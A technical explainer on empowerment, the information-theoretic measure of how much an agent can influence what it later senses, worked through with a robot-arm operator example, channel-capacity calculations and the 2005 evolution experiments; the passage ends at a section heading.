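# Empowerment: measuring what an agent can do, and modelling people who act through machines

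## What empowerment is and the ideas it rests on

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent could influence what it later senses. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, three computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire, proposed it with simulated organisms in mind in *Empowerment* (2005) and gave more examples that year in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*. Researchers have since applied it to people who work through machines.

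Suppose an operator uses a joystick to steer a robot arm in another room and watches it on a screen. Empowerment measures how many different outcomes she could bring about from the arm's current position and tell apart on her screen, regardless of what she actually does. If the arm has jammed, there is only one outcome, whatever she does with the joystick. The count is also one if the arm works but the screen has frozen, because she can't tell the outcomes apart.

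### Why the 2005 papers wanted a single utility

The designer of an adaptive robot usually writes a utility function for it, a rule that scores situations as better or worse, and has to write a new one for each new robot or task. Klyubin and colleagues asked whether one function could serve for all of them, partly for a biological reason. Natural selection gives a species feedback mostly through deaths, and populations are often small, so Klyubin and colleagues conjectured that organisms have some local signal of how good their present situation is, one that requires neither a long history nor knowledge of the whole world. Homeostasis, the regulation of variables such as body temperature and sugar levels, comes close to such a signal, but the variables that matter differ between phyla.

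The 2005 argument for empowerment uses the examples of a bacterium, a chimpanzee and a person with a bank account. Sugar concentration is a good score for the bacterium, rank in the group for the chimpanzee and money for the person, but each score is useless to the other two. According to the argument, all three give the agent more options. More sugar lets the bacterium survive longer and so reach more places, higher rank gives the chimpanzee a wider choice of mates, and money lets the person do more things. The simplest example is the board game Othello, where strategy improved sharply once players discovered that they could use "mobility", the number of moves open to a player, as a stand-in for the strength of a position. The resulting rule of conduct is "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

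Counting moves works for a board game but not for an agent with a body, because several actions may have the same result and one action may have different results on different occasions. Whether two results are the same also depends on who is looking. A reader who turns a page with the left hand and one who turns it with the right end up at the same page, but the two turns felt different. A neurosurgeon might observe that you can make a particular neuron fire, but you will never know you have this power if you never perceive its effect. Klyubin and colleagues therefore counted only differences that reach the agent's own sensors. They were following the psychologist James Gibson, who held that animals take in the world in terms of what they can perceive and do in it. Gibson himself would not have welcomed this use of his ideas, because he rejected Shannon's theory of information for perception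 on the ground that the world does not speak to observers. Klyubin and colleagues replied that the mathematics does not require a sender with intentions.

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in a survey also titled *Empowerment*, concede that the work so far offers no conclusive argument for the biological hypotheses behind empowerment, including the idea that evolution favours it. The definition does not depend on these hypotheses, so the operator at the joystick has a certain empowerment whether or not her ancestors' empowerment helped them survive and reproduce.

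### The perception-action loop

Applying the idea requires a description of how an agent's actions affect what it later senses. Klyubin and colleagues divide everything into three variables, each with a value at each time step. The sensor, S, is everything the agent senses at that moment, and the actuator, A, is what it does. R is the rest of the system, including the environment and the agent's own body. At time t, the state of R produces the sensor reading, and the agent chooses an action based on that reading. The action and the current state of R then determine the next state of R, possibly with some randomness, and that state produces the next sensor reading.

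For the operator, S is the picture on the screen and A is the position of the joystick. R includes the arm, the cable, the cups on the table and the lag in the video, none of which she can access directly. She can notice an action's effect only if it passes through R and changes a later S.

Normally S also affects A, as when she pushes left because she saw a cup on the left. To find out what she could do, Klyubin and colleagues removed that link and let the actions take any values, independently of what the agent has sensed. They describe such an agent as having "free will" (their quotation marks). This leaves a path from actions through the world to the sensors, and communication engineers have long known how to measure such a path.

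### Mutual information and channel capacity

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, founded the theory that they use. A channel, in this theory, is a table of probabilities: for each symbol x that a sender may put in, the chance p(y|x) that the receiver gets the symbol y. Mutual information is how many bits the output tells about the input on average, given how often the sender uses each symbol:

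$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}p(x)\,p(y\mid x)\,\log_2\frac{p(y\mid x)}{\sum_{x'}p(x')\,p(y\mid x')}$$

The fraction compares the chance of seeing y after x with the overall chance of seeing y. If x makes no difference to y, the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0.

Suppose the joystick has two positions, left and right, and a lamp shows which way the arm went. If the operator uses both positions equally often and the lamp is always right, each flash reveals which of two equally likely positions she chose, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If she pushes left nine times out of ten, the lamp is just as accurate, but the mutual information drops to 0.47 bits because her choice is easier to predict without it. If the lamp flickers at random, the mutual information is 0.

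So mutual information depends on the operator's habits as much as on her equipment. Channel capacity takes the habits out, by letting the frequencies of the inputs vary and keeping the best result:

$$C=\max_{p(x)} I(X;Y)$$

With the faultless lamp, the capacity is 1 bit, however unevenly she uses the two joystick positions. If the lamp instead shows the wrong direction one time in ten, using both positions equally often transmits 0.53 bits. No other mix transmits more, so the capacity is 0.53 bits. An operator who pushed left nine times out of ten would transmit only 0.21 bits over the same link.

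Klyubin and colleagues stress another difference between mutual information and capacity. Mutual information is symmetric, so you learn exactly as much about the joystick from the lamp as about the lamp from the joystick, and the value could be the same if some hidden third thing drove both. Capacity assumes that somebody can set the input at will, so it describes a causal relationship. You can calculate capacity by hand for two positions, and there is a standard algorithm for larger tables.

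### The definition and its limits

Empowerment is what results when sequences of actions take the place of the input and a later sensor reading takes the place of the output. In n steps it is

$$\mathfrak{E}_n=\max_{p(a_t,\dots,a_{t+n-1})} I(A_t,\dots,A_{t+n-1};\,S_{t+n})$$

or in words: the maximum, over all probability distributions on sequences of n actions, of the mutual information between the sequence and the sensor reading n steps after it begins. The number n is the horizon. (The list of actions printed in the earlier 2005 paper runs on to time t+n, which is one action too many; *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* has it right.) The distribution that attains the maximum is only a device for scoring a situation, as Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) point out in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, and no model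 of what the person will do.

An agent with a hundred actions has zero empowerment, the lowest possible value, if the results of those actions all look the same to it. This is true of the operator with the frozen screen, even if the arm is knocking cups off the table.

An agent that can produce any of N outcomes at will, and can tell them apart, has log₂ N bits of empowerment. Two outcomes give 1 bit, eight give 3 bits, and each doubling adds one more. Klyubin and colleagues calculate this for an agent on an infinite square grid that senses its own position and can step in four directions or stay put. In one step it can reach five cells, which gives log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. Two steps allow twenty-five sequences of actions but reach only thirteen different cells, since some sequences, such as left-then-right and right-then-left, end in the same place. Its empowerment over two steps is therefore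 log₂ 13, or about 3.70 bits. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) credits Salge and colleagues with the general rule that, in a discrete world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable states.

When outcomes depend partly on chance, empowerment can be a fractional number of bits. As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note, a capacity describes coding over repeated uses, so an empowerment of 0.53 bits does not mean that the operator has half a choice. With many pushes and a clever scheme of repetition, she could send nearly 53 yes-or-no messages per hundred pushes, with as few errors as she liked. But any single push still shows up wrongly one time in ten, and that error rate matters more to somebody who has only one chance to stop the arm.

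Researchers also differ in what they use as the output. Klyubin and colleagues allowed a series of sensor readings, or the agent's memory, in place of the final reading. Several later papers use the state of the world instead of a sensor reading. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use the whole sequence of states up to the horizon and let the person react along the way. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a sensor again, as a filter that selects the part of the future the agent seeks to control. These versions can give different numbers for the same person in the same situation, so a figure in bits means little unless the reader knows which version produced it.

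Managers speak of empowering their staff when they hand over decisions or budgets, and in everyday use "empowerment" usually implies that somebody feels more confident or has gained something worth having. The formula does not measure feelings, permissions or benefits. A clerk with full authority over a machine that never reports back has zero empowerment with respect to it, while a toy robot with a working bumper has some. Readers most need to keep the two senses apart in work such as *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* (2025), which places the formula inside an account of power among people.

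### The extended agent and active inference

The agents of 2005 were points on a grid, and their designers stipulated where sensors and actuators ended and the world began. The boundary is less obvious when a person uses a machine. Schoeller, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Trust as Extended Control*, treat the two together as an extended agent, whose perception-action loop runs through the machine. On this view, a crane brings loads too heavy for any human body under human control. The same view would count the motors and cameras of the operator's robot arm as part of A and S, whereas a stricter accounting leaves them in R. The machine extends her only if she can model it much as she models her own limbs, so that she knows how it will respond to her actions. The preprint of the paper illustrates the shift with a driver for whom "I am driving my car" becomes "I am driving to Liverpool".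 It also draws on extended cognition, the idea of the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers that some of our thinking takes place outside the head. For example, the owner of a phone no longer remembers the numbers in it, only how to find them. Schoeller and colleagues base their account of trust on the extended agent.

They take their psychology from active inference, a theory on which agents perceive and act to reduce the surprise expected under their model of the world. In this theory, the brain models how hidden states of the world cause sensations, and predicts the sensations to come. When a prediction fails, the agent can change the belief (perception) or change the world to fit it (action). Because surprise is hard to compute directly, the theory uses an approximation called free energy. Precision is the confidence attached to a belief, defined as its inverse variance. An operator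 who expects the gripper to close by two centimetres, give or take a millimetre, has a more precise belief than one who expects two centimetres, give or take a centimetre. Precision affects learning, because errors that the brain rates as reliable shift its beliefs further. It also affects planning, because someone with precise beliefs about how the arm responds can think many moves ahead before their predictions become too uncertain.

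Active inference also offers an explanation of the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects. When sensation matches prediction, "I caused that" is the best explanation. When somebody else lifts your arm, you have the sensation without the prediction. This feeling is a belief and is distinct from empowerment. Schoeller and colleagues introduce empowerment as a measure of the control an agent "has and perceives", but in the 2005 definition, perceiving means that a sensor registers the effect. An operator could feel fully in control of an arm that was replaying yesterday's movements if her own movements happened to match, but her empowerment over it would be zero.

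Knowledge nonetheless connects the theory and the measure. In *Active Inference*, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), including both Polani and Friston, calculate one-step empowerment from an agent's beliefs in a tiny maze. The agent can go left, go right, or visit a cue. One arm of the maze, chosen at random, holds cheese, and the other gives a shock. An agent that enters either arm is stuck there permanently with the same observation. The cue shows which arm has the cheese. At the start the agent has three actions but only 1 bit of empowerment, because left and right both offer an even chance of cheese or shock, so they count as a single action. Inside an arm it has 0 bits. After it visits the cue, all three actions have different and predictable results, and its empowerment rises to log₂ 3, about 1.585 bits.

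Only the agent's knowledge changes between the start of the maze and the visit to the cue. An operator could likewise gain bits of empowerment, calculated from her own beliefs, by learning how the arm responds, without any new hardware. Wilson and colleagues also suggest that exploration raises empowerment in general, and that an agent that reduces free energy therefore does not need empowerment as a separate goal. Their evidence is one maze with three actions, in which they set the agent's beliefs by hand.

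## What an agent can do and what it does

An operator who has learnt how her robot arm responds may still use it for the same job in the same way every day. This routine does not lower her empowerment, because the formula contains nothing about her habits. According to *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025), the calculation holds fixed the probability of each outcome after each action and varies only the frequencies of the actions. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) picture this as removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains.

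Calculating mutual information requires knowing how often each action occurs, but an agent with no behaviour of its own has no such frequencies. In *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, Jung, Polani and Stone (2012) consider the two natural choices, which are to use every action equally often, making the calculation easy, or to use the frequencies that maximise the mutual information. That maximum is the capacity. They argue for capacity with an example in which the two choices give very different answers.

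### A hundred actions with two outcomes

Suppose an agent has 100 actions. In its present state, 99 of them lead to the same outcome and one leads to a different outcome. The operator would be in this position if her panel had 100 buttons, of which 99 did nothing and one opened the gripper.

If she presses all the buttons equally often, the mutual information between button and outcome is close to zero, at 0.056 nats or 0.08 bits. Jung and colleagues give it as about 0.05 nats. (A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits.) The capacity is log 2, about 0.69 nats, which is exactly 1 bit.

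Both numbers are correct. The low one applies to somebody who presses buttons at random. The gripper stays shut ninety-nine times in a hundred, and an observer who sees it stay shut learns almost nothing about which button she pressed. The capacity is the most the panel allows, and a person reaches it by pressing the working button half the time, so that every press sends a clear yes-or-no message. She can divide her other presses among the ninety-nine dead buttons in any way, so many distributions attain the maximum.

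The figure for random pressing also depends on how the designer listed the actions. If the panel had nine hundred more dead buttons, the figure would fall to about 0.01 bits, but the capacity would still be 1 bit because the operator could do the same things as before.

Longer horizons make the problem worse. Jung and colleagues describe an environment with three states and two actions, in which one state is a trap that no action can leave. In one of the other states, the two actions lead to different places, so the agent has two options. Over five steps it has 32 possible sequences of actions, most of which end in the trap. Jung and colleagues convert the information into an effective number of options by undoing the logarithm. If the agent uses all sequences equally often, that number falls from 2 over one step to 1.14 over five. Under capacity, it is 2 at every horizon. The falling values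 are what we would expect if only one of the 32 sequences kept the agent out of the trap. An average over random behaviour would therefore show almost no control in a state where the agent can still choose whether to enter the trap.

Capacity is an optimistic measure here, because it is calculated as if the agent will find the one sequence that works. A clumsy agent, or one that did not know about the trap, would very probably miss it.

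### Three distributions that are easy to confuse

Work on empowerment involves three distributions over actions: the one that attains capacity, the one that describes how the agent behaves, and the one followed by an agent that seeks highly empowered states. A goalkeeper, whom Jung and colleagues mention in passing, can illustrate all three. Before a penalty, he knows nothing about the kicker, so he stands in the middle of the goal, from where he can quickly reach either side.

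To calculate a goalkeeper's empowerment in the middle of the goal, one finds the mix of dives whose results would carry the most information about which dive he chose. That mix might have him dive left a third of the time, dive right a third of the time and stand still otherwise, wherever the ball was going. Goalkeepers actually watch the ball and dive after it, and the calculation does not predict that they will follow the mix. Walking to the middle before the kick is a separate behaviour, which an agent would show if it compared positions by their empowerment and moved to the one with the highest.

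In their survey, Salge and colleagues warn against confusing the capacity-achieving distribution with the actions of an agent driven by empowerment. Such an agent works out how it could affect the world, but does not follow that distribution when it acts. Under a simple rule used by Jung and colleagues, the agent calculates the empowerment of the state each available action leads to, then takes the action with the highest value. They also calculated three-step empowerment for a simulated taxi on a five-by-five grid. It was high in the centre, low in the corners, and raised at and around a square where a passenger was waiting, because the taxi could do something there that it could not do elsewhere. They expected an agent that followed the rule to find such squares without any reward for doing so.

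*The Geometry of Empowerment* makes the same separation with a hiker on a mountain that is easier to descend than to climb. A hiker who seeks empowered states climbs to the peak, where her empowerment is highest and every trail is open, and stays there without using any of those options. The paper describes this as "being in control". It describes using the options, as a hiker does when she walks down one of the trails, as "actively exerting control".

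Names for these quantities vary. *The Geometry of Empowerment* uses "potential empowerment" for the capacity and "effective empowerment" for the information that a particular set of skills carries into the future. It credits the distinction to Philippe Capdepuy, who wrote of "actualized" empowerment. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "on-policy empowerment" for the quantity that depends on behaviour. It also points out that nobody can literally optimise the empowerment of a state, because it is already a maximum. Training can bring an agent's behaviour closer to the capacity or lead the agent to states where the capacity is higher.

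A robot said to "maximise empowerment" may be maximising the effective quantity. According to *The Geometry of Empowerment*, many methods that teach robots skills without a reward do this, though some of their papers mention empowerment. A robot trained this way learns to do many things with clearly different results, but it does not learn to go where it would have the most options.

### Potential and actual empowerment in the T-maze

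Wilson and colleagues similarly distinguish potential from actual empowerment. Potential empowerment assumes that the agent could adopt any distribution over its actions, which they call the free choice assumption. An agent with goals will not adopt most of these distributions, so actual empowerment counts only those that the agent's preferences leave open. In an example they borrow from Polani, a footballer with the ball at his feet has a great deal of potential empowerment over where it goes next. When he is in front of an open goal, his desire to score leaves him one option, so his actual empowerment is much smaller.

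In the maze, potential empowerment is 1 bit at the start, 0 bits inside an arm and about 1.585 bits after a visit to the cue. Suppose the agent loves cheese and plans well, so it always visits the cue and then goes to the arm with the cheese. At each step, one action has probability 1. Since the action is certain in advance, the outcome gives no information about it. The agent's actual empowerment is therefore zero throughout, even just after the cue, when its potential empowerment is highest.

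Pooling many runs does not change this. The agent goes left about as often as right because the cheese moves, but it finds cheese every time. Because the outcome never varies, it carries no information about which action led to it.

Actual empowerment is therefore a strange measure of control. An agent stuck in one arm of the maze scores zero, and so does an agent that has just worked out where the cheese is and is about to get it. A less competent agent that went to the wrong arm one time in ten after visiting the cue would score 0.47 bits, entirely because of its mistakes. Wilson and colleagues found actual empowerment too narrow for their claim that exploration raises empowerment, so they calculated potential empowerment instead. They think actual empowerment could still help to tell types of agent apart.

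### Realised influence and its upper bound

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the information a person's behaviour carries into events can never exceed the person's empowerment. They consider a person who has one of several possible goals and acts on it. The realised influence is the information that the person's actions, averaged over those goals, carry into the course of events. Because people react to what they see along the way, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues measure it with directed information, a version of mutual information that counts only what passes from actions to later states. They use the matching version of capacity, which also lets the person react. The result is

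$$I(\mathbf{A}\to\xi\mid s)\;\le\;\mathfrak{E}(s)$$

where **A** is the person's sequence of actions, ξ is the sequence of states that follows and s is the state at the start. This part of their proof needs only one step. Capacity is the largest value that any way of behaving could produce, and the person's own behaviour is one of those ways. The joystick and lamp are a small instance: an operator who pushes left nine times in ten transmits 0.47 bits through a link with a capacity of 1 bit.

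Realised influence has two parts: information about the person's goal from the course of events, and variation in their actions that the goal does not explain, such as slips, experiments and arbitrary choices. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues remark that the second part vanishes for somebody who pursues each goal deterministically, so that the goal and the situation together determine every action.

Suppose that four cups are on the table in front of the robot arm, and the operator wants one of them. If she goes straight for it, the whole movement carries at most log₂ 4, or 2 bits, of information, even if the arm could trace thousands of distinguishable paths. If she always wants the red cup, the movement carries no information. She could use the rest of the capacity only by acting at random, which people who know what they want avoid. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore describe pursuing a goal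 and maximising directed information as opposite activities.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared capacity with realised influence in 1,000 random environments of 50 states each. In every state, a simulated person had eight actions, each with random chances of leading to five outcomes. The person wanted one of these outcomes and took the action most likely to produce it. Average capacity was 0.585 bits and average realised influence was 0.497 bits, or 85 per cent of capacity. The two measures picked the same best state in 57.8 per cent of the environments, compared with 2 per cent expected by chance, so realised influence is an informative but unreliable guide to capacity in this setting. The setting also favours agreement, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say, because the simulated person might want any of the outcomes. People have no interest in most of what they could do with a real machine.

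### What a log of behaviour can show

Suppose an engineer wants to work out how empowered the operator was from a month of her joystick records. If her varied pushes led to varied movements, the records give a lower bound on her empowerment. With enough data, a realised influence of 2 bits from some starting position means that her empowerment there was at least 2 bits.

A log in which an operator does little is not enough to show that she has low empowerment. Suppose two operators both push left all day. One has a working joystick, and the other has a joystick with a wiring fault that sends the arm left whichever way she pushes. Their logs are identical, but if left and right are the only two positions, the first operator has 1 bit of empowerment and the second has none. An engineer can find the difference only if somebody pushes right. A log can show low empowerment if it covers everything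 the operator could have done, for example because she tried every button many times and nothing ever changed.

Even the minimum requires that the pushes caused the movements. An operator might push left whenever she sees the arm begin to drift left, and the log would then show a correlation between the joystick and the arm even if the cable had been cut. In their survey, Salge and colleagues therefore require the analyst to rule out any common cause of action and outcome, and any influence of the outcome on the action. Klyubin and colleagues recommend testing the channel with random actions that depend on nothing else. They add that Judea Pearl's methods for inferring causes from observation can replace this test under certain conditions, such as when the complete state of the system is recorded at every step. A simulation can easily provide such a record, but it is hard to get one in a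 workshop.

Empowerment ignores behaviour, so an option nobody uses counts as much as one used daily. In the survey's opening example, most people would probably say it is better to own a corkscrew, even if they have no bottle to open. Suppose an operator can bring about eight distinguishable outcomes, and an emergency stop button adds a ninth. Her empowerment rises from 3 bits to 3.17, whether she presses the button every day or never. The rise is small because the measure is logarithmic, and it would be the same if the button switched on a light instead.

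However, the stop button adds nothing to the operator's empowerment if she cannot tell from her screen that the arm has stopped, because only effects that she can perceive count. The button still matters to a colleague whose hand is near the gripper. An operator with low empowerment may therefore still be able to do serious harm, so empowerment would be a poor guide in an accident investigation.

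### Options the person does not know about

A person can have an ability without using it. People who speak French keep that ability when they are silent, and an emergency stop is installed so that it will work on the day somebody needs it. The objection that an option must be more than a possibility in the machine to count as a person's ability is therefore weak for options the person knows about but doesn't use.

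Options that a person would never take are harder to handle. The operator could swing the arm into her colleague, and that option counts as much towards her empowerment as any other distinguishable outcome. Excluding the options her preferences rule out would move the measure towards actual empowerment, which is zero for anyone whose preferences determine every choice.

The objection is strongest for options that the person does not know about. If none of the hundred buttons on the panel had a label, the operator might know that one of them opens the gripper but not which one. The panel would still have a capacity of 1 bit, and there would still be a button she could press to open the gripper, but most people would deny that she can open it at will.

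Defenders of the measure can reply that the analyst may calculate empowerment from the operator's beliefs instead of the true table of probabilities. As far as she knows, every button has a 1 per cent chance of opening the gripper. All hundred rows of her table are the same, so her choice of button has no effect on what she expects to see, and her empowerment is zero. Once somebody labels the working button, it is 1 bit. If she has time to experiment, she can do without the label. Suppose that the gripper stays open once it has opened, and she has a hundred presses. She can press each button in turn, which is certain to open it, or press the same button a hundred times, which almost certainly will not. Calculated from her beliefs, her empowerment over a hundred steps is 0.96 bits, nearly as much as with the label, although she may need up to a hundred presses to open the gripper instead of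 one.

Wilson and colleagues call the version based on the true table objective empowerment and the version based on beliefs subjective empowerment. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, had already required that any measure meant to guide behaviour be computed from the agent's point of view, since an agent can only act on information it has. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) applies this idea to a simulated agent that does not know the state of its food. The paper calculates a separate empowerment for each combination of a location and a belief about the food, so two agents in the same place can have different values.

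If the agent's beliefs are incomplete but otherwise correct, there is a definite relation between the two versions. The survey by Salge and colleagues gives it as

$$\mathfrak{E}_{\text{free}}\;\le\;\mathfrak{E}(K)\;\le\;\mathfrak{E}(R)$$

and credits the proof to Capdepuy. On the left is the empowerment of an agent that knows nothing about the current state of the world and works with an average over all states. On the right is the average empowerment of an agent that always knows the state exactly. In between is an agent that can recognise some context K, such as which half of a room it is in. An agent that cannot tell certain states apart has to average their tables, which makes its actions look more alike, and this can never raise the capacity. The unlabelled panel is an extreme case, with 0 bits on the left and 1 bit on the right.

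False beliefs break this relation. The operator who unknowingly watches a recording of yesterday's movements may believe that she has several bits of empowerment when she has none. Another operator, who has given up on a button that has since been repaired, may believe that she has less than she does. The believed and actual figures can agree even when an operator is wrong about what every action does. Suppose that somebody has swapped the left and right contacts of her joystick without telling her, so every push sends the arm in the opposite direction from the one she expects. She still correctly believes that she can send the arm either way and tell which way it went, so both figures are 1 bit.

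The reply therefore meets the objection about unknown options, but a figure calculated from beliefs measures what a person thinks she can do rather than what she can do. Wilson and colleagues would like a third quantity, "true empowerment", for what an agent can in fact do given its mistakes and preferences, but they concede that they have no working definition of it. Until there is one, an analyst who wants to know what the operator can do has to calculate both figures and check, for each push, whether the arm does what the operator predicts.

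## Choosing the agent, the actions, the sensors and the horizon

To calculate the operator's empowerment, an analyst needs a table that gives the probability of each outcome after each action. To fill it in, the analyst must decide whose actions to count, which differences in the result matter, how far ahead to look, which state to start from, and what the machine does by itself.

### Whose empowerment

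An analyst could ignore the arm and ask what the operator can do with her own hands in the room where she sits. Or the analyst could ignore the operator, taking the arm's motor commands as the actions and its camera as the sensor. A third option is to treat the arm as part of the operator's environment, between the joystick and the screen. A fourth is to treat the operator and the arm, including its motors and camera, as one extended agent.

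Putting the arm in the environment suits somebody who wants to know what the operator can do through it. She has no empowerment over the cups in the other room without the arm, so the figure also shows what the arm adds. Treating the pair as one agent suits somebody who wants to compare whole teams, but it can hide a loss of control. Suppose the arm can put its gripper in any of eight places, and the joystick cable has come loose, so that the arm follows its own program. The pair still has 3 bits, because the motor commands are among its actions, but the operator has none. (Designers of assisting machines also measure capacities that run from one partner to the other.)

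The operator's figure has a ceiling that no improvement to her joystick can lift. Her joystick movements H affect the motor commands M, which affect the arm's position W, which affects the screen S. The data-processing inequality, a standard result of information theory, covers such chains. If X affects Z only through Y, then Z cannot carry more information about X than it carries about Y, or more than Y carries about X. Applying it twice gives

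$$I(H;S)\;\le\;I(M;S)\;\le\;I(M;W)\;\le\;C(M\to W)$$

where the last term is the capacity of the channel from motor commands to the arm's position. This holds however she uses the joystick, including the use that attains her empowerment. With a gripper that can reach only eight places, she has at most 3 bits, even if the joystick has a thousand settings.

*Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours* (Capdepuy, 2010) proves the same bound for a single agent. The agent's empowerment cannot exceed the capacity of its motor channel, from actions to the world, or of its sensor channel, from the world to its readings, and it can be well below both. An agent that can see but not hear, and can act only by making sounds, has no empowerment, however good its eyes and voice. The operator would likewise have 0 bits if the arm could reach only four places, all on the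 left of the table, and the camera showed only the right, even if the camera could distinguish many positions there.

The ceiling applies only if all her influence goes through the machine. If she can walk over and push the arm by hand, she may have more empowerment than the motors allow. If she can watch the arm through a window, she may see results that its camera misses. The arm's own empowerment, calculated at its camera, then no longer limits hers, but the capacity of the channel from motor commands to position still does. If her calculated empowerment is higher than the machine's channel permits, the analyst has therefore made a mistake or left out a path.

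### Which differences count as outcomes

A reader who can turn a page with either hand has three options, which are to use the left hand, use the right, or leave the page alone. If the outcome is the page in view, there are two possible outcomes and empowerment is 1 bit. Including what the reader feels makes it three outcomes and 1.58 bits. Klyubin and colleagues count every difference at the agent's own sensors, which gives the higher figure. The lower figure is more useful to somebody who only wants to know whether the reader can get to the next page.

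The same choice can inflate the operator's measured empowerment. She can feel which way she pushes the joystick. If the analyst includes that feeling in S, her empowerment is at least 1 bit even when the machine's arm has jammed. To check for this, the analyst can repeat the calculation with the machine unplugged. If the result is above zero, S contains something that does not depend on the machine.

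Leaving too much out of S causes the opposite error. Salge and colleagues repeat an example from 2005 that measures an agent's empowerment over five steps on a grid with a box in the middle. If the agent can push the box but S contains only the agent's own position, empowerment is the same in every cell, as though there were no box. Adding the box's position to S raises empowerment near the box, because routes that end in the same cell may leave the box in different places. The agent's actions have the same effects as before, but S now records more of them. If the box is too heavy to move, it lowers empowerment nearby by blocking the way, and sensing it makes no difference. Likewise, a second camera would add nothing for the operator if it showed only things that the arm cannot change.

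A sensor can also record too much. If S recorded every action the agent had taken, each sequence of actions would count as a different outcome, and empowerment would be the logarithm of the number of sequences, whatever the agent's situation or the world it was in. Salge and colleagues call this kind of problem the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because beings who know everything and can do anything have no reason to prefer one situation to another.

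### The 2005 evolution experiments

Klyubin and colleagues tested how closely sensors and actions have to match by using a computer to evolve each to suit the other. Their world was an infinite square grid. A source in the central cell gave off a signal with strength 2 in that cell and 1/d² at distance d. The agent's sensor sampled the signal at a set of points fixed relative to the agent. It reported which point had the strongest signal, choosing at random if several tied, so a sensor with twenty points had twenty possible readings.

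In the first experiment, the agent could stay put or step to one of the four adjacent cells, and the sensor evolved. A sensor could have up to twenty points in the 21-by-21 square of cells centred on the agent. Its fitness was the agent's empowerment over four steps, minus a small penalty for each point. The search began with five random sensors. In each generation, each of the five sensors produced five offspring, which had gained or lost points, and the best five of the parents and offspring survived. Klyubin and colleagues ran the search at least ten times for each of six starting cells, with 1,000 generations per run.

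The second experiment fixed the sensor and evolved the actions. The sensor had sixteen possible readings and gave a rough bearing to the source. The agent could have up to ten actions, each a jump of at most four cells horizontally and four vertically. The table gives the empowerment, in bits, of the best designs.

| Starting cell | Evolved sensor, fixed actions | Evolved actions, fixed sensor |
|---|---|---|
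| (0, 0), at the source | 4.322 | 4.000 |
| (10, 0) | 4.322 | 4.000 |
| (10, 10) | 3.907 | 4.000 |
| (20, 0) | 3.248 | 2.807 |
| (20, 10) | 2.858 | 2.807 |
| (20, 20) | 2.807 | 2.807 |

The highest value in the first experiment, 4.322 bits, is log₂ 20, the most that a sensor with twenty readings can give. The agent can reach 41 cells in four steps, so a sensor that reported its exact position would have given log₂ 41, or 5.36 bits.

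The evolved sensors were of two kinds. For the three starting cells nearest the source, the points formed a cluster that roughly measured the agent's displacement from the source. When the agent started at the source, the cluster was centred on the agent, and when it started ten cells to the right, the cluster was at the far left of the square, where the source was. For the three cells further out, the points formed an arch that measured the direction of the source. The source lies outside the sampling square for these cells, so the strongest reading mainly shows its direction. The search had no built-in notion of distance or direction, and it produced each kind of sensor in the region where that kind gave more bits.

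The evolved actions also depended on the starting cell. Near the source, four actions were enough for full control of the sensor after four steps. Further away, the agent could not travel far enough to change the bearing much. For example, it could not reach the far side of the source. The search cut its actions to two or three there. When Klyubin and colleagues allowed longer jumps, four actions gave the full 4 bits from all six cells.

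Repeated searches found nearly the same sensors for four of the six cells, but the equally good sets of actions varied much more. Salge and colleagues explain that an agent has to take information from the environment in whatever form it comes, but can choose its own actions freely. The ceiling of 4 bits may also have contributed to the variety, since any set of actions that reliably produced all sixteen readings would tie for best.

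These figures describe the fit between a sensor and a set of actions in a particular place. An agent with the same five moves scored between 2.807 and 4.322 bits, and each score was the best the search found for a given place. Klyubin and colleagues infer that, in evolution, an agent living in complete darkness should lose its eyes if seeing uses resources. But if the agent can also produce a flash, they expect empowerment to favour keeping both the eyes and the flash, whether or not the flash is useful.

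### Horizon and delay

A longer horizon gives the agent more sequences of actions and gives their effects more time to appear. Suppose the operator can push the joystick in four directions at each step, and the screen lists every movement the arm has made. Over three steps she can produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 different lists, so her empowerment is 6 bits. If each movement appears one step late, the list shows only the first two when the analyst measures it, which leaves 16 lists and 4 bits. In general, with k distinguishable options per step, n steps and a delay of d steps, her empowerment is (n − d) log₂ k bits if n is greater than d, and zero otherwise. An analyst who chose a horizon no longer than the delay would therefore find that the operator had no control over the arm, even if it worked perfectly.

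The same 4 bits could have another cause. If the screen showed only the arm's final position on an open grid, the 64 sequences would lead to just 16 different cells, even with no delay. Capdepuy distinguishes the source horizon, the number of actions that count as input, from the destination horizon, the number of later readings that count as output. The analyst can therefore separate the two causes by keeping to three pushes but taking the reading one step later. The figure for the delayed list then returns to 6 bits, while the figure for a screen that shows only the final position stays at 4.

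A short horizon misses anything that takes longer to reach. Over one step, an agent locked in a small room has the same empowerment as an agent in an open field, as long as the walls don't block its first move. Over five steps in a maze of 10 by 10 cells, Salge and colleagues report values from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, which correspond to about 11 and 46 reachable cells, so the measure separates dead ends from junctions. Over 100 steps, the agent could get from any cell to any other, so every cell would have the same empowerment, log₂ 100, or about 6.64 bits.

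When a person operates a machine, the horizon should be longer than the delay but short enough for the starting position to matter. If an arm takes two seconds to stop, measuring whether the operator can stop it needs a horizon of more than two seconds. Empowerment values for different horizons are not comparable, even after dividing by the number of steps, because empowerment need not grow in proportion to the horizon. On the open grid with four directions, one push gives 2 bits but three pushes give only 4.

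### The starting state and what the operator knows of it

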